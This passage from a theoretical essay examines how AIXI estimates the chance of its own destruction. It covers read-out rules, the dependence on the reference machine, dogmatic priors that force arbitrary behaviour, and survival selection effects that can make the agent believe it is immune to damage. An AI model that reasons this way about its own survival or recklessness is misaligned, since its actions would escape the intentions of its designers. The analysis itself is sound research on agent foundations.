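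The hypothesis that percepts could continue after the hardware is destroyed may well be false, but it could still be short, and AIXI receives no percept after a fatal fall that could refute it. Whether death is the more complex hypothesis depends on how a hypothesis picks out the agent's hardware, and what happens to that part of the program when the hardware breaks.

### Locating the observer

Hutter (2009), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, explains why a hypothesis needs such a part. He argues that a theory of the whole universe can't be used for prediction until we add the observer's location. His extreme example is the string 1 10 11 100 101 and so on, which lists the whole numbers in binary. A very short program can write it, and it contains every finite pattern, including a complete description of our universe if that description is finite. But to predict anything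 with the string, we would have to know where in it to look, and specifying that place is equivalent to specifying the universe.

The same added complexity arises on a smaller scale. A young child who believes it is the centre of the world has no trouble locating itself. Once it accepts it is one person among billions, it needs further information to specify which one it is.

*Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind* (Leuenberger, 2014) summarises Hutter's proposal to minimise the combined length of the world model and the program that locates the observer. For a rich record, this combined length can be far shorter than a list of the data. Leuenberger notes that a human brain can store at least petabytes, so a human-like state of mind assembled at random would take roughly that much to describe. A state of mind that really occurred takes far less, because we can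 describe it with the laws of physics and a program that finds it in the history they generate.

Leuenberger also points out that this second program can perform any computation on the world's description, not just copy part of it. In AIXI's case, the program is the read-out rule, the part of a hypothesis that determines which bits of the modelled world reach the agent as percepts.

If the world model takes w bits and the read-out rule takes r bits, the hypothesis has weight 2^(−(w + r)). When two hypotheses share a world model, w cancels and the ratio of their weights depends only on the lengths of their read-out rules.

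itaibn0 is right that every hypothesis of this kind has to pick out the robot. But if a stopping hypothesis and a continuing hypothesis pick it out in the same way, they use the same number of bits to do so, and those bits cancel too. Cyan's exception makes the two hypotheses differ in length only if the rule needs extra bits to keep delivering percepts when the hardware fails, which is true of some rules but not others.

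### What different read-out rules predict

A rule might copy the contents of a fixed location in the robot's memory. Since the robot moves, the rule has to follow the memory chip rather than a fixed point in space. If the power fails and every cell then reads 0, the rule delivers 0 forever, which makes this a blank hypothesis. If the chip shatters and the rule follows the fragments, it might deliver noise until they come to rest and then a constant value.

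A rule that requires a working sensor may need a few more bits, because it must distinguish a working camera from a wrecked one. It outputs nothing when there is no working sensor, which makes it part of a stopping hypothesis.

A third possible rule reads the working sensor but includes a fallback for when there isn't one. A constant fallback adds little complexity, but an ordinary view of the beach is likely to add much more. Before the crash, the modelled camera turned the modelled light into pixels. Afterwards the rule has to do this itself, so it needs a viewpoint, a direction, a field of view and a way of turning light into an image. This is the sort of exception that Cyan had in mind.

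But some programs don't use a modelled camera to produce images. A video game typically stores a position and a direction, and draws the scene as it would look from there. One of AIXI's hypotheses could do the same, with a viewpoint that follows the robot's body. When the robot jumps, the viewpoint drops to the foot of the cliff and the program keeps drawing. This program would need an extra instruction to end the percepts. If the robot's camera has never failed, the program might also be shorter than one that reproduces the same record by modelling a lens, a sensor and a cable, although later damage to the camera could be evidence against it.

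Where the rule reads the data also matters. Hutter gives the data stream from our sensory nerves as an example of subjective experience. Leuenberger objects that damage to the visual cortex can change a person's experience without changing the nerve signals, and so uses the state of the whole brain instead.

The robot has a similar ambiguity. One rule might read percepts from the cable that leaves the camera, and another from the memory where the computer stores the images. The two rules give the same percepts while the robot works, and a fall that wrecks all of it stops the cable's signal and blanks the memory. But suppose an anvil crushes the computer and misses the camera, which has its own battery. The cable still carries images, so the cable rule predicts that the percepts will continue, without any exception to the laws of physics. Cyan's argument is therefore weaker for an anvil that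 destroys only the computer than for a fall that destroys the whole robot.

Bensinger's complaint also retains some force here. He told Cyan that AIXI can consider every way the world could be, but not every way it could be located in the world. Read-out rules let AIXI consider many possible locations for the source of its percepts, but they don't locate the computation that chooses its actions.

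A commenter called V_V suggested that some hypotheses come close to doing this. They take one more action from AIXI, ignore all its later ones, and hand control to a subroutine inside the modelled world that acts in AIXI's place. If that last action drops an anvil on the subroutine's hardware, the hypothesis predicts lower rewards. The subroutine can't be AIXI itself, which is uncomputable, so V_V expected a mixture of computable approximations. V_V still thought it would be hard for AIXI to come to give such hypotheses a high weight in a world where some mistakes are permanent, and suggested that it would need suitable prior knowledge and tutoring, as humans do.

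### Two illustrations with numbers

Nobody knows how long the shortest program of each kind is, but we can use two sets of invented numbers to illustrate how much depends on these lengths. In both sets, the stopping, blank and continuing hypotheses share one world model of w bits and fit the robot's record equally well. They differ only in how many extra bits their read-out rules need.

In case A, percepts come from modelled hardware, so a hypothesis needs a long fallback to continue the view of the beach without a camera. Stopping adds 12 bits to the shared length w, blank percepts add 10 and continuing adds 30. The weights are therefore 2^(−(w + 12)), 2^(−(w + 10)) and 2^(−(w + 30)), which are in the ratio 262,144 to 1,048,576 to 1. The continuing hypothesis has a probability of 1 in 1,310,721, or about 8 in 10 million.

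In case B, drawing the scene from a viewpoint takes little code, but ending or blanking the picture requires an added test. Stopping adds 14 bits, blanking adds 14 and continuing adds 10. The weights are then in the ratio 1 : 1 : 16, so the continuing hypothesis has a probability of 16/18, or about 89%.

| Hypothesis about the fall | Extra bits, case A | Probability, case A | Extra bits, case B | Probability, case B |
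|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Stopping | 12 | 20% | 14 | 5.6% |
| Blank | 10 | 80% | 14 | 5.6% |
| Continuing | 30 | 0.00008% | 10 | 89% |

If the blank hypothesis carries a reward of 0, the theorem of Martin and colleagues implies that AIXI can treat it and the stopping hypothesis as one when it evaluates the jump. The probability of death, counting both hypotheses, is then almost 100% in case A and about 11% in case B. So AIXI gives death a substantial probability even when survival is the simplest hypothesis by 4 bits, though whether that stops it from jumping depends on the rewards.

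These figures include only one program of each kind, and adding more could change them a lot. Suppose that 20 of the 30 bits in case A's continuing rule choose details of the view, and that every setting of those bits gives a program that works. There are then 2^20 such programs, with a combined weight of 2^20 × 2^(−(w + 30)) = 2^(−(w + 10)), which equals the weight of the blank hypothesis. The probability of continuing rises from 8 in 10 million to 4/9, or about 44%. Extra bits lower the combined weight of a class of hypotheses only to the extent that those bits must take particular values.

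The same correction can favour death. If case B has sixteen blank programs of equal length, each with a different constant image and a reward of 0, their combined weight is 16 × 2^(−(w + 14)), which again equals 2^(−(w + 10)). The probability of continuing then falls from 89% to 16/33, or about 48%.

The continuing rule is 20 bits longer than the blank rule in case A and 4 bits shorter in case B, a shift of 24 bits. Changing the programming language might be enough to cause such a shift, since the standard theorem, as *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) states it, guarantees only that the change in complexity is bounded by a constant.

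## Does the answer depend on the language in which complexity is measured?

A change of reference machine can change which hypothesis about the jump is shorter, but only within a limit. Suppose U and V are two universal machines. A programmer can write an interpreter for V that runs on U. Putting this interpreter in front of any V program gives a U program that does the same thing, so for every hypothesis ν,

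K_U(ν) ≤ K_V(ν) + c,

where c is the length of the interpreter in bits. An interpreter for U that runs on V gives a similar bound in the other direction. Neither length depends on ν. This result is the invariance theorem.

For a pure predictor, the constant adds a modest, fixed amount to the limit on bad predictions. If a 1,000-bit program generates the data and the interpreter takes 200 bits, the limit rises from 1,000 to 1,200, however long the data continue.

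*Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) gives a version of this guarantee that also covers probabilistic hypotheses. The loss for each prediction is its log loss, −log₂ of the probability the predictor gave to the bit that occurred. On any data, the mixture's total loss exceeds that of any hypothesis in it by at most −log₂ of that hypothesis's initial weight.

Like the original bound, these limits cover only the percepts that follow the actions AIXI actually takes.

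### One pair of hypotheses in two languages

Suppose that the robot on the cliff has only two hypotheses, which share a world model. Under both, staying on the cliff top gives a reward of 0.5 per step. Under the safe hypothesis, jumping to the beach gives 0.51 per step. The fatal hypothesis adds the exception that after a jump, the robot receives a black image and a reward of 0 forever. AIXI plans a thousand steps ahead.

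One programming language has ready-made commands for collisions and breakages, and the exception costs 5 bits in it. Another has good commands for drawing scenes but none for breaking things, and there the exception costs 30 bits. (All of these numbers are invented.)

| | Physics language | Graphics language |
|---|---:|---:|
| Cost of the exception | 5 bits | 30 bits |
| Odds of safe to fatal | 32 to 1 | 1,073,741,824 to 1 |
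| Probability of the fatal hypothesis | 3% | about 1 in a billion |
| Value of staying | 500 | 500 |
| Value of jumping | 494.5 | 510 |

So AIXI stays if it uses the physics language and jumps if it uses the graphics language. If it stays, the odds are still 32 to 1 after a million steps, whether or not the fall would kill it.

Now suppose that the inductor only predicts the robot's data while someone else controls the robot and makes it jump. If the picture goes black, the inductor loses about 5 bits in the physics language and about 30 in the graphics language. The black picture rules out the safe hypothesis in both languages, so the two inductors make the same predictions from then on, and the difference between their losses stays at about 25 bits.

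The example treated death as the exception, as Bensinger would. If survival is the exception instead, the odds are reversed and the robot stays, whichever language is used. Even with a prize of 1 per step on the beach, jumping would be worth only about 30 in the physics language and almost nothing in the graphics language.

The invariance theorem limits how far a change of language can move these odds. The difference in length between two hypotheses can change by at most the combined length of the two interpreters. But an interpreter of 1,000 bytes is 8,000 bits long, so the limit is far too loose to rule out a shift of 25 bits.

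Sterkenburg points out that the order of the choices matters. If we fix two machines and then let the data grow, the data's complexities on the two machines, divided by its length, converge. But if we fix the data and then choose the machines, the difference in complexity can be anything. A robot deciding whether to jump has a fixed record, so the convergence is little help to it.

### Dogmatic priors

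In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter show that a bad choice of machine can give AIXI a "dogmatic" prior, which makes it follow almost any rule of behaviour the designer chooses.

Take the rule "always stay". Leike and Hutter start from an ordinary universal mixture ξ and define an environment ν that copies the predictions of ξ for as long as the agent obeys the rule. After the first disobedient action, ν gives a reward of 0 forever, which they call hell. They then mix the two, using a small number ε:

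ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ.

The result is still a universal mixture, because every hypothesis in ξ keeps some positive weight. While the robot obeys, ν and ξ assign each percept the same probability, so the odds between them stay at 1 to ε. If ε is 0.01, AIXI remains about 99% confident in ν whatever it perceives on the cliff top.

Leike and Hutter scale values so that the best possible future is worth 1. Disobeying is worth 0 in ν and at most 1 in ξ, so its expected value is at most ε/(1 + ε), which is a little under 0.01. The robot therefore stays as long as it expects staying to be worth more than 0.01.

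This doesn't require a large handicap. Leike and Hutter calculate that the dogmatic machine needs at most −log₂ ε extra bits, rounded up, to run the ordinary one, which is 7 bits for ε = 0.01. Seven bits would raise the limit on a predictor's bad predictions by at most seven. But they are enough to keep AIXI on the cliff top indefinitely, even if a reward of 1 per step is available somewhere safe nearby.

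The dogma can even make AIXI predict badly. Suppose AIXI receives a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, and its dogma is a rule that gets only every third bit right. That rule earns an average reward of 1/3, which is well above ε, so AIXI keeps following it and does worse than random guessing.

In *Versions of AIXI can be arbitrarily stupid*, a LessWrong discussion of the theorem, a commenter describes an AIXI that only ever outputs "I am stupid". Its trainers could punish it until it expected less than ε reward from continuing, at which point trying something else would become worthwhile. But the commenter noted that if ε is small enough, consistent punishment may be impossible, because a stray cosmic ray might occasionally deliver a reward.

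Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), shows that the trick works without putting the whole mixture inside a single hypothesis. Each environment has a partner that behaves identically while the agent obeys but sends the agent to hell if it disobeys. The new prior gives the partner much more weight than the original environment. In the cliff example, this corresponds to a language in which leaving out the deadly exception takes more bits than including it.

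### What the theorem implies about a fatal act

The reward in hell is 0 forever, so, by the theorem of Martin and colleagues, AIXI assigns hell the same value as death. A robot with the dogma "always stay" therefore acts as if it were almost sure that jumping would kill it. It survives on a real cliff, but it would be just as unwilling to step off a kerb.

The construction also works for the rule "stay for 99 steps, then jump". Leike and Hutter prove that, for an agent with a finite lifetime, every policy is the only optimal one under some universal mixture. So there is a version of AIXI that jumps at step 100 because it is convinced that staying any longer leads to hell. This means that neither "AIXI will jump" nor "AIXI will learn not to jump" is true for every reference machine. The theorem doesn't determine which is true for a sensible choice of machine.

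The indifference prior, another of their constructions, removes the preference altogether. If there are two actions and AIXI cares about the next m steps, every program on the new machine begins with m extra bits, one per step. If the bit for a step is 1, the machine swaps the two actions before passing the robot's choice to the rest of the program. All strings of extra bits have equal weight, so for every hypothesis on which "jump" means jump at step 100, there is an equally weighted one on which it means stay. AIXI then has no reason to prefer either action, and its tie-breaking rule decides whether it goes over the edge.

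A Bayesian agent can overcome a dogmatic prior in one class of environments. If the agent can always return to any situation it has left, and its effective planning horizon grows without limit, its behaviour approaches the best possible whatever positive prior weights it started with. A fatal fall clearly violates the first condition, because the agent cannot return to its earlier situation.

### A robot that won't leave its corner

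Aslanides (2016) put a dogmatic prior into a working program in *AIXIjs*, a master's thesis supervised by Leike and Hutter. The agent is a computable variant of AIXI that considers a limited set of small worlds and estimates the value of its plans by random sampling. In the standard set-up, it starts in the top left corner of a 10 × 10 grid and has 200 steps to find a dispenser that gives 100 points with probability 0.75 at each step. It usually plans six steps ahead.

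Aslanides started the agent with a high probability, but not certainty, that the squares next to it were traps. An agent in a trap loses 5 points per step forever, while an agent waiting in the corner loses 1 per step. The grid contained no traps, but the agent stayed in the corner for the whole run and never received a positive reward.

Aslanides chose the fearful prior by hand, so the result shows what such a prior does but isn't evidence that ordinary languages produce one. It also concerns a missed reward, since no square was actually dangerous.

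Another experiment, in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017), better shows how hard it is to avoid an arbitrary choice. It tested an agent that acts on the simplest hypothesis it has not yet ruled out. The hypotheses differed only in where the dispenser was, so none was obviously simpler than another. Aslanides, Leike and Hutter therefore numbered the squares row by row and counted low numbers as simple. When the dispenser gave a reward every time, this agent did much better than a Bayesian agent that weighted every square equally, because the low-numbered squares happened to be near the start. It would presumably have done less well if the numbering had started from the opposite corner.

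### Would an ordinary language be good enough?

An obvious objection is that nobody would build AIXI on a machine designed to make it stupid. Leike and Hutter call their machines unnatural. One participant in *Versions of AIXI can be arbitrarily stupid* suggested that we "just pick a random language (eg C++)" without adding anything weird, but said we don't know whether this would work. Another thought the problem would arise only in a language designed to cause it, and the first shared this instinct but noted that it was not a proof.

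This seems a good reply to the dogmatic prior, but it's less convincing for the cliff, which doesn't depend on a contrived language. The physics and graphics languages are both reasonable, and neither has a command about robots or cliffs. They differ in what their designers thought programmers would often need, and that was enough to change the robot's choice.

Another commenter described a case with the same structure as the cliff. Two theories of physics fit every observation so far. An experiment would distinguish them, but it will destroy the universe if a particular one of them is true. The decision to run it must depend on each theory's prior probability, since no safe observation distinguishes them.

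Averaging over languages does not remove the need to choose, because the average is another universal mixture and someone has to choose its weights. Suppose the physics and graphics languages get equal weight, and the safe hypothesis is equally long in both. The physics language contributes nearly all the weight of the fatal hypothesis, and averaging halves that contribution, so the odds of safe to fatal become about 64 to 1. Jumping is then worth about 502, so the robot jumps. If the physics language gets three quarters of the weight instead, jumping is worth about 498 and the robot stays.

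### The search for a natural machine

In 2010, Markus Müller tried to rank universal machines by how easily they can simulate one another. Leike and Hutter describe how he assigned a probability to one machine simulating another, which is higher if the interpreter it needs is shorter. He then looked for a stationary distribution, a set of weights on the machines that stays the same when each machine passes on its weight according to these probabilities. Machines that many others can simulate using short interpreters would have received high weights, but no stationary distribution exists.

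We could also accept only machines that can simulate, and be simulated by, some standard machine using short interpreters. This would exclude the more elaborate tricks, but we would still have to choose the standard machine, and simple dogmas might still get through. In the example above, the dogmatic machine needs only 7 bits to simulate the ordinary one. The interpreter that lets the ordinary machine simulate the dogmatic one has to specify little more than the ordinary machine, ε and the rule, which could be as short as "always stay".

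Sterkenburg doubts that the theory of universal prediction can single out one universal machine. Choosing a universal machine is mathematically equivalent to choosing a computable set of weights for the hypotheses, so choosing a language amounts to choosing a prior. The theory's case for a universal predictor is that it eventually succeeds on any computable pattern, which is true of all universal predictors. An argument for one of them therefore has to come from outside the theory, and Sterkenburg suspects that it would amount to an argument for a particular inductive bias, an assumption about what the world is like.

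He also reports Neth's dilemma for people who are untroubled by this. They can answer that different universal predictors eventually converge, or that a computable predictor can approximate an uncomputable one, but not both, because two computable approximations need not converge. Defenders of AIXI have a further difficulty, because even the exact, uncomputable versions need not come to agree about a jump that none of them makes.

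The defender could still deliberately choose a language with short commands for gravity, impact and broken cameras. This might well keep the robot on the cliff top, but its caution would then come partly from the knowledge of falls that the defender used to choose the language.

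## What does the agent infer from dangers it survives?

The choice of language sets the robot's initial odds between a dangerous world and a safe one. Martin and colleagues prove that surviving a risk always shifts these odds towards the safe world, and that AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying at the next step eventually shrinks to zero, even if the danger is real and constant.

### A crumbling ledge

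Suppose the robot works on a crumbling ledge, and in the true environment μ each step has a 1% chance of ending the robot's percepts. Normalising μ gives a second environment, μ_norm, which we can call the safe twin of μ. The robot never dies in μ_norm, but the next percepts have the same relative probabilities as in μ.

The twin, μ_norm, divides the 1% that μ leaves unassigned among the possible percepts, so it assigns whichever percept arrives a slightly higher probability than μ does. If the loss in μ at a step is L, μ assigns the percept (1 − L) times the probability that μ_norm does. By Bayes' rule, each survived step therefore multiplies the odds of μ to μ_norm by 1 − L. This factor is never more than 1, so the odds of danger never rise. This result is Theorem 10 of Martin and colleagues.

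Suppose that the twin is 20 bits longer than μ. The odds then start at 2^20, or 1,048,576 to 1, in favour of the risky hypothesis. After n survived steps they are 2^20 × 0.99^n to 1, which reaches even odds when

n = 20 / (−log₂ 0.99) ≈ 1,380.

Each survived step provides only about 0.0145 bits of evidence. If the risk were 50% per step, each would provide one bit, and the odds would be even after 20 steps.

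If AIXI had only these two hypotheses, its estimate of the risk would be 1% multiplied by its confidence in μ:

| Steps survived | Odds of μ to its safe twin | Estimated risk of the next step | Chance of surviving this long in μ |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1,048,576 to 1 | 1.00% | 100% |
| 500 | 6,900 to 1 | 1.00% | 0.7% |
| 1,000 | 45 to 1 | 0.98% | 0.004% |
| 1,380 | 1 to 1 | 0.50% | 1 in a million |
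| 2,000 | 1 to 512 | 0.002% | 2 in a billion |

The estimate hardly moves for a thousand steps and then falls sharply. The odds at any point are the starting odds multiplied by the value in the last column. The twin starts at million-to-one odds against, so it reaches even odds only after the robot has had a million-to-one run of luck.

AIXI's mixture also contains hypotheses with levels of risk between those of μ and the twin. Suppose one with a risk of 0.1% per step is 5 bits longer than μ. It outweighs μ after about 383 survived steps, and the twin doesn't outweigh it until about step 10,400. AIXI would then conclude fairly soon that the ledge is less dangerous than it had thought, but only much later that there is no danger at all.

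### Why the twin is a short hypothesis

The 20 bits are invented, but there is a limit to how much longer the twin can be if μ is computable. A program for the twin can contain the whole program for μ, plus a routine that does three things at each step:

1. Compute the probability that μ gives to every possible percept.
2. Add these probabilities together.
3. Divide each of them by the total.

The same routine works for every computable μ whose totals are never zero, so a model's counterpart is at most a constant number of bits longer than the model, even if the model takes a million bits.

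This weakens Cyan's argument that survival is the hypothesis that needs a complex exception. The twin does contain an exception, but it doesn't have to describe what the robot sees after an accident, because μ already supplies the percepts that a lucky survivor would receive.

The routine doesn't work for all of AIXI's hypotheses. A computer can only approximate some of them from below, so the total in step 2 may keep growing, and the quotient may fall after it has risen. The twin of such a hypothesis might not be in AIXI's mixture. Martin and colleagues assume that the mixture contains the twin of the true environment, which they don't consider very restrictive. The total must also never be zero, which *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* requires for any computable division. The ledge example meets this condition because its total is always 0.99.

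### The estimate goes to zero

Theorem 9 states that if the true environment is computable and safe, AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying tends to zero, whatever actions it takes. The proof relies on the convergence theorem that Hutter (2005), in *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence*, describes as Solomonoff's central result. AIXI's probabilities for the next percept converge to the true ones, which sum to 1. The amount by which AIXI's probabilities fall short of 1, which is its estimated chance of dying, therefore tends to zero. *Sequence Prediction based on Monotone Complexity* uses the same step for predictors in general.

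Theorem 11 reaches the same conclusion for a risky μ. The proof sums the expected squared difference between AIXI's probabilities and those of the safe twin, μ_norm, over all time steps. No history is more probable under μ than under μ_norm, so the sum expected under μ is at most the sum expected under μ_norm, which Solomonoff's bound limits to ln 2 × K(μ_norm). Because this bound is finite, the expected squared differences must shrink to zero. AIXI's predictions therefore approach the twin's, and the twin has no loss.

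We don't need the full proof to see why this happens on the ledge. Multiplying AIXI's estimated chances of surviving each successive step gives the probability it assigned at the outset to surviving all of them. This product can't fall below about one in a million, because the twin guarantees survival and started with about a millionth of the weight. If AIXI went on estimating a 1% risk forever, the product would fall to zero, so its estimate can't stay at 1%.

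Martin and colleagues state that the convergence in Theorem 11 happens with μ-probability 1, but it isn't obvious what this means when the robot will almost certainly die. Wyeth and Hutter show that each semimeasure corresponds to a probability distribution over finite and infinite histories. On the ledge, the chance of surviving n steps is 0.99^n, so the infinite histories have a total probability of zero. But the theorem is about a limit, which only an infinite history can have. If the theorem means that the robot will almost surely see its estimate shrink to zero, it is false, because the robot will almost surely die. If it means that the infinite histories on which the estimate doesn't shrink to zero have probability zero, it is true, but the infinite histories on which the estimate does shrink to zero also have probability zero.

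The theorem is more informative if the robot has some chance of living forever. Suppose that the first step is safe and every later step t has a risk of 1/t². The robot then has a 50% chance of never dying. But the true risk tends to zero, as AIXI's estimate does, so the estimate is right. In general, except on histories with a total probability of zero, a robot lives forever only if its risks have a finite sum and therefore tend to zero. So under μ there is no chance that AIXI lives forever and its estimate tends to zero while the true risk does not.

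The bound under μ_norm is more useful because it also applies to finite lives. When the risk is the same at every step, the probabilities in μ_norm over n steps are exactly those in μ given that the robot survives all n. So for robots that have lasted n steps, the total squared difference between their predictions and the twin's is on average at most ln 2 × K(μ_norm), however large n is. If the twin's complexity is 1,000 bits, the limit is about 693. When the risk depends on what the robot has seen, the bound no longer applies exactly to survivors, because they will have met fewer of the dangerous situations.

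### Is the growing confidence a mistake?

Martin and colleagues find these results counterintuitive and attribute them to an "observation selection effect", meaning that AIXI only experiences histories in which it is still alive. *Learning Russian Roulette*, a post on LessWrong, describes the same effect informally. In its example, you have survived many rounds with one bullet in six chambers. You compare the hypothesis that everyone has a 1/6 chance of dying each round with the hypothesis that everyone else does but you are sure to survive. Each round you survive multiplies the odds in favour of the second hypothesis by 6/5. If the second hypothesis takes 20 more bits to describe, and so starts out 2^20 times less likely, it catches up after about 76 rounds.

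The post points out that any hypothesis has a version with "but I survive for sure" added, whose probability can rise relative to the original's but never fall. The safe twin is one such version. The post's author worries that a rational agent that lives long enough will therefore kill itself, unless it really can't die.

One commenter replied by counting survivors. Suppose one person in N is unkillable, and an ordinary person has a 1 in N chance of surviving K rounds. If N² people each attempt 2K rounds, about N unkillable people and one ordinary person will survive, so nearly all the survivors who think they are unkillable will be right.

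This defends the inference only if the prior is reasonable, and the post's author doubted that such exceptional people were possible. AIXI's prior has the same weakness, because the twin's weight comes from a program's length and may not match any real frequency. If no robot is immune, every robot that comes to believe in the twin is wrong, but few robots will come to believe in it. Of a million robots on the ledge, about one will last 1,380 steps, and nearly all the others will die while they still estimate the risk at about 1%.

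A similar dispute concerns humanity's survival. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argued that people who rely on the historical record systematically underestimate the frequency of catastrophes that destroy observers, because nobody can find such a catastrophe in their own past. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that survival is ordinary evidence of low risk. In the paper's thought experiment, Jack lives on Earth, where a supervolcano might have ended all life before he was born, and Jill studies Earth's history from Mars. Only Jill could have discovered that life on Earth had ended, but she and Jack have the same relevant evidence about eruptions, so Thomas concludes that they should make the same estimate of the risk.

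An engineer who watched the robot from a safe distance would be in Jill's position. If she thinks μ and its twin equally likely, she expects the robot to survive the next step with probability 99.5%. Seeing it survive would lower her confidence in μ to about 49.75%, and seeing it die would raise it to 100%. On average her confidence stays at 50%, as it should. The robot makes the same inference when it survives, but it can't make the opposite one if it dies.

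Thomas also explains why survivors can seem to be badly misled. In an example from Ćirković and colleagues, each generation has a 1/2 chance of an eruption, and life has a 1/10 chance of surviving each eruption. Survivors would typically find eruptions in only 1/11 of past generations, which is 5.5 times lower than the true rate.

But most people who find that record don't live in such a dangerous world. As an invented example, suppose a record of 55 generations shows five eruptions, and the true rate per generation is either 1/2 or 1/11. Survival alone favours the lower rate by about 1.7 trillion to 1, because life would almost never last 55 generations at the higher one. Given survival, the five eruptions favour the higher rate by about 900 to 1. Together, the evidence favours the lower rate, which matches the record, by about 1.9 billion to 1. Thomas thinks people who see an anthropic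 shadow count the evidence from the eruptions but neglect the evidence from survival.

Survivorship bias is a problem in other cases. Thomas imagines a researcher who seeks out centenarians on a Mediterranean diet and finds that none of them has had a fatal heart attack. This is poor evidence for the diet, but it would be good evidence if the researcher had chosen them at random when they were young. AIXI's case is like the second one because its prior is set before the robot takes its first step. Thomas concedes that the case of Jack and Jill relies on a disputed principle about when to match one's beliefs to known chances. AIXI doesn't have to choose when to do this, because its prior and Bayes' rule determine what it believes. Given the prior, its growing confidence seems to be a correct inference.

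### A sound ledge or an immune robot?

After surviving 2,000 steps, the robot still has to infer why it survived. The twin normalises μ everywhere, so it guarantees further percepts both on the ledge and after a jump from the cliff. Another hypothesis might keep the ordinary physics of falling but make this ledge solid rock. Both fit the robot's steps on the ledge equally well, so those steps never change the odds between them.

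Suppose the hypothesis that the ledge is solid takes 5 more bits than μ, and the hypothesis of general immunity takes 20 more. After 2,000 steps, AIXI has almost ruled out μ, but it still favours the solid ledge over immunity by 32,768 (2^15) to 1. It treats the ledge as safe and the cliff as about as dangerous as before. If we swap the two lengths, AIXI becomes almost certain that it is immune, and surviving many small dangers may make it reckless about a large one.

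Other evidence can rule out the possibility that there was no danger. *Learning Russian Roulette* notes that you could check for a broken gun by firing it into the air. If it fires, the idea that you are special remains. If the robot drops rocks on the ledge and sees it crumble, the hypothesis that the ledge is solid loses its weight. With the original lengths, AIXI would then favour immunity over luck by about 500 to 1.

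Even an AIXI that believes it is in the twin may not jump. Suppose that in μ a jump has a 98% chance of being fatal, a 1% chance of a soft landing in water and a 1% chance of leaving the robot broken on the rocks with no further reward. In the twin, the last two outcomes have a 50% chance each. The robot would assign probability 1 to its percepts continuing, but might still stay on top of the cliff.

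### The cliff that AIXI never jumps from

All of this evidence comes from risks that the robot has taken. Martin and colleagues illustrate what happens when an agent doesn't take a risk, using a figure of an environment with two actions. Action a is safe and always brings the percept e. Action a′ is a jump off a cliff, which is certainly fatal and brings no percept. They write that "AIXI will never take a′", so its history is aeaeae and so on.

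On this history μ has no loss, so the odds between μ and a rival hypothesis that differs only about the jump stay at their prior value. This is consistent with Theorem 11, which covers only the actions AIXI actually takes. Martin and colleagues summarize the result by saying that AIXI learns that it will live forever, but not necessarily that it is immortal.

Martin and colleagues prove that an agent with non-negative rewards avoids certain death if it already knows the true environment. This doesn't prove that AIXI will never jump, because AIXI has to rely on its prior. That claim can't be true for every reference machine, since Leike and Hutter's construction provides one on which AIXI stays for 99 steps and then jumps, so it is better treated as an assumption of the example. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* notes that AIXI generally explores too little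 to get rid of its prior's bias, but more exploration would hardly help here, because jumping once would kill the agent.

The rival hypothesis in the figure also can't be the twin, because the probabilities of the next percept in μ sum to zero after a′, and normalising them would mean dividing zero by zero. If the robot had even a 0.1% chance of surviving the jump, the twin could scale up the probabilities of what the robot would perceive as a survivor. When death is certain, those probabilities are all zero, so the rival has to specify what the robot perceives after the jump, perhaps a view of the beach or an endless black image.

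The argument that the twin needs only a constant number of extra bits therefore no longer applies. The probability AIXI assigns to survival depends on how many bits it takes to describe such a continuation, which again depends on what the read-out rule does when there is no working camera.

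## Can it learn about its own death from damage, other agents or a teacher?

The robot doesn't have to jump to learn what happens to its percepts when a camera stops working, because someone can unplug the camera while everything else keeps running. AIXI's defenders have suggested many such lessons, using damage to the robot, the fate of other machines or a teacher's punishments. A lesson can't change the length of a program, but it can rule out short programs that predict survival and ensure that the remaining programs include parts that also determine what happens in a fatal fall.

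### Breaking one part at a time

In *The Problem with AIXI*, Xia proposes putting AIXI through a long series of barely safe hardware changes, such as sticking a magnet to a fuse, which slows the robot's right arm. She also suggests a scanner that adds the states of the computer's transistors to AIXI's percepts. After enough of this experience, she expects AIXI to have a correct model of its own hardware.

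AIXI can easily learn from the magnet. An anonymous AIXI researcher who commented for Bensinger explained that if one action has the effect of another from some step onwards, the agent is just facing a different computable environment. AIXI would believe that it had chosen to stretch out its left arm, see the right arm move instead, and drop the hypotheses that predicted otherwise. In the same way, evidence from the magnet favours programs in which the arm's speed depends on a fuse. Those programs also predict what will happen if the fuse blows, which AIXI may never have seen.

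However, slight damage doesn't rule out the belief that total damage would be harmless. Rob compares AIXI to people who accept that partial brain damage impairs the mind but believe that complete brain damage sets it free. The robot could similarly treat its camera as a filter between itself and a world it could otherwise see perfectly. Grit, scratches and fog on the lens fit this hypothesis as well as they fit the hypothesis that the camera produces the picture, so they can't change the odds between the two.

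Unplugging the camera does change the odds, because the view should become perfect if the camera is a filter and go black if the camera produces the picture. Disconnecting a motor is a similar test. Xia thinks that AIXI should easily learn that its actions are useless when its motor is dead. Rob replies that it might expect to keep affecting the world in another way, perhaps by lifting heavier objects telepathically once its clumsy body is gone. But if someone disconnects the motor and nothing moves, the telepathy hypothesis survives only with an added condition, such as that the power begins when the whole body is gone. The robot therefore learns more from losing one part completely than from slight damage to every part.

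The computer is harder to test. If someone switches it off and on a hundred times, AIXI sees the clock jump forward a hundred times and comes to no harm. Like Armok_GoB's time skips, this experience will make AIXI careful about anvils only if AIXI also expects that nobody would repair a crushed computer.

Rob raises a related problem with teaching AIXI not to tamper with its recent memories. The trainers could let it tamper and then punish it, but if the tampering makes it forget what it did, it won't remember the lesson either. Xia suggests punishing it earlier, when it gets close to its memory but before it tampers.

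### An agent with several bodies

In a comment on *The Problem with AIXI*, itaibn0 described an AIXI that can lose a whole body, including the computer, and still receive percepts. It runs on several machines in different places, which share all their data and act as a single agent. Each percept combines the readings from every machine, with a blank for any sensor that isn't working. If one machine breaks, the agent finds that it can no longer see or act there. itaibn0 asked whether such an agent would really behave irrationally about the destruction of all its machines.

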